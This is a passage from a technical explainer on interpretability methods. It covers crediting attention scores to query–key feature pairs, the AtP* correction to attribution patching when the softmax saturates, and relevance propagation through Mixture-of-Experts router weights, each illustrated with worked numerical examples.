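(a + b) · (c + d) = a·c + a·d + b·c + b·d

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Kamath and colleagues list the largest pairs without dividing a pair's credit between its members. This avoids having to choose a rule for dividing the interaction, and it shows which features matched, which separate totals for the query and the key would hide. When Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" in a similar prompt, "Mary" on the query side interacts with "token after Mary" on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" on the query side interacts with the same feature on the key side. The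 other two pairings of these features contribute little.

They also calculate how much each head carries along each connection in the graph, to identify which attention patterns to explain. To test the explanation of "Sally", they changed the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle on the token "Sally", but only where a chosen 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged. When they removed the feature, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature acts through the gate, because the heads could still have copied the same content.

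As with routers, the result depends on whether later components can change in response. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They think that later heads, when not frozen, compensate by attending to the right token.

In another example, most of the credit goes to the gate. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The main difference between the two cases is which heads attend to the word "banana". Heads that promote "Yes" attend to it when the colour fits, and heads that promote "No" attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Features on "banana" also influence both answers, but the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ.

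To check this, they kept the question about a yellow banana, added a "red" feature to the query side of these heads and suppressed a "yellow" one. The first group of heads attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". A graph with frozen attention patterns would credit "banana" in both cases and omit the comparison with the colour, even though that comparison decides the answer. The choice of path matters here because the two groups of heads do different things with similar content.

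The method explains attention scores, not the final attention pattern. A token with a score of 5 gets about 95 per cent of the attention if its only rival scores 2, but about 5 per cent if the rival scores 8. Explaining why a head attended to one token therefore requires knowing why the others scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand. Their examples also cover only a small selection of prompts and one family of models, so they don't show how often an answer depends mainly on attention patterns.

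### When the softmax is nearly flat

Gradients can miss an important change in attention even though attention weights vary continuously. With two tokens, the attention weight a on the first is the sigmoid of its attention score minus the second's. Suppose the head would add 3 to the answer score if it attended only to the first token, and 1 if it attended only to the second. It then contributes 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a.

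In the clean run the first token leads by 8, so a is 0.9997. In the corrupted run it trails by 2, so a would be 0.119. An experimenter who patches the corrupted query into the clean run would see the following:

| Method | Change in attention on the first token | Change in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Run the patched model | −0.88 | −1.76 |
| Attribution patching | −10 × 0.00034 = −0.0034 | −0.007 |
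| Recompute the attention, then use the gradient | −0.88 | −1.76 |

The sigmoid is almost flat at a lead of 8, so attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of about 260. The same can happen with an LSTM gate that is almost fully open or closed.

The last row is the correction that Kramár and colleagues use in AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching. For a query, it is

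estimated effect = (attention after the patch − clean attention) · ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of the answer score with respect to the attention weights. They run the model on both prompts and combine the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the new attention weights. Keys take more work, because changing one key affects the attention of every later token, but they found an efficient way to do this too. Correcting all the queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

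The correction matches the full patch exactly in this example only because everything after the attention weights is linear. In a real model, later layers can still respond in ways the gradient misses. On prompts about cities in Pythia-12B, many of the components that plain attribution patching wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention. Most of the improvement in that test came from recomputing the attention weights.

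AtP* also tries to handle effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by about 4 per cent, the estimated total is zero and the component appears to have no effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 5.0, so the average is above zero. The average is a poor measure of the component's total effect, but they use it mainly to decide which components to test by real patching.

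### Applying the rules to a router's weights

While the set of selected experts stays fixed, a router's gate weights scale those experts' outputs smoothly, much as attention weights scale values. Achtibat and colleagues say that routers are difficult for relevance propagation because they combine a softmax with multiplication, and they include Mixtral among the models they test.

Signal-take-all would give each selected expert its whole contribution and the router nothing, as direct logit attribution does. AttnLRP's rules give a more interesting result. Suppose expert i would add eᵢ to the answer score if its gate weight were 1, and its actual gate weight is gᵢ. The equal split gives the weight gᵢeᵢ/2. Passing this back through the softmax gives the router score sᵢ a credit of

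½ · sᵢ · gᵢ · (eᵢ − ē)

where ē is the average of the experts' effects, weighted by their gate weights. The router's scores therefore get credit only if the selected experts have different effects. If they would all add the same amount, the credit is zero. This fits the intuition that shifting weight between equally good experts makes no difference, and the factor in brackets also resembles the one in the training gradient that Yoon and colleagues describe.

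For example, suppose two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and effects of 3 and 1. Their router scores get credits of about 0.39 and −0.20. But adding the same number to both scores doesn't change Mixtral's weights, so the scores could just as well be 1.0 and 0. The credits would then be about 0.20 and 0. The sum is the same, but how it is divided between the two scores depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

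The rule also compares only the experts that ran. In the two-expert example with A and B, only A runs, so ē equals A's own effect and the router's score gets no credit. That is right in the original example, where B would have added the same amount, but the score would also get no credit if B would have ruined the answer.

This is also why the correction in AtP* doesn't carry over directly to expert selection. An attention head computes a value vector for every available token, including those that get almost no attention, so the gradient for each attention weight already reflects what that token would supply. In a sparse layer, one can recompute the router's new selection exactly but must still run the new expert to find out what it adds. With a smooth gate, all the information needed for the calculation is usually available, and the remaining problem is how to divide credit for the interaction.
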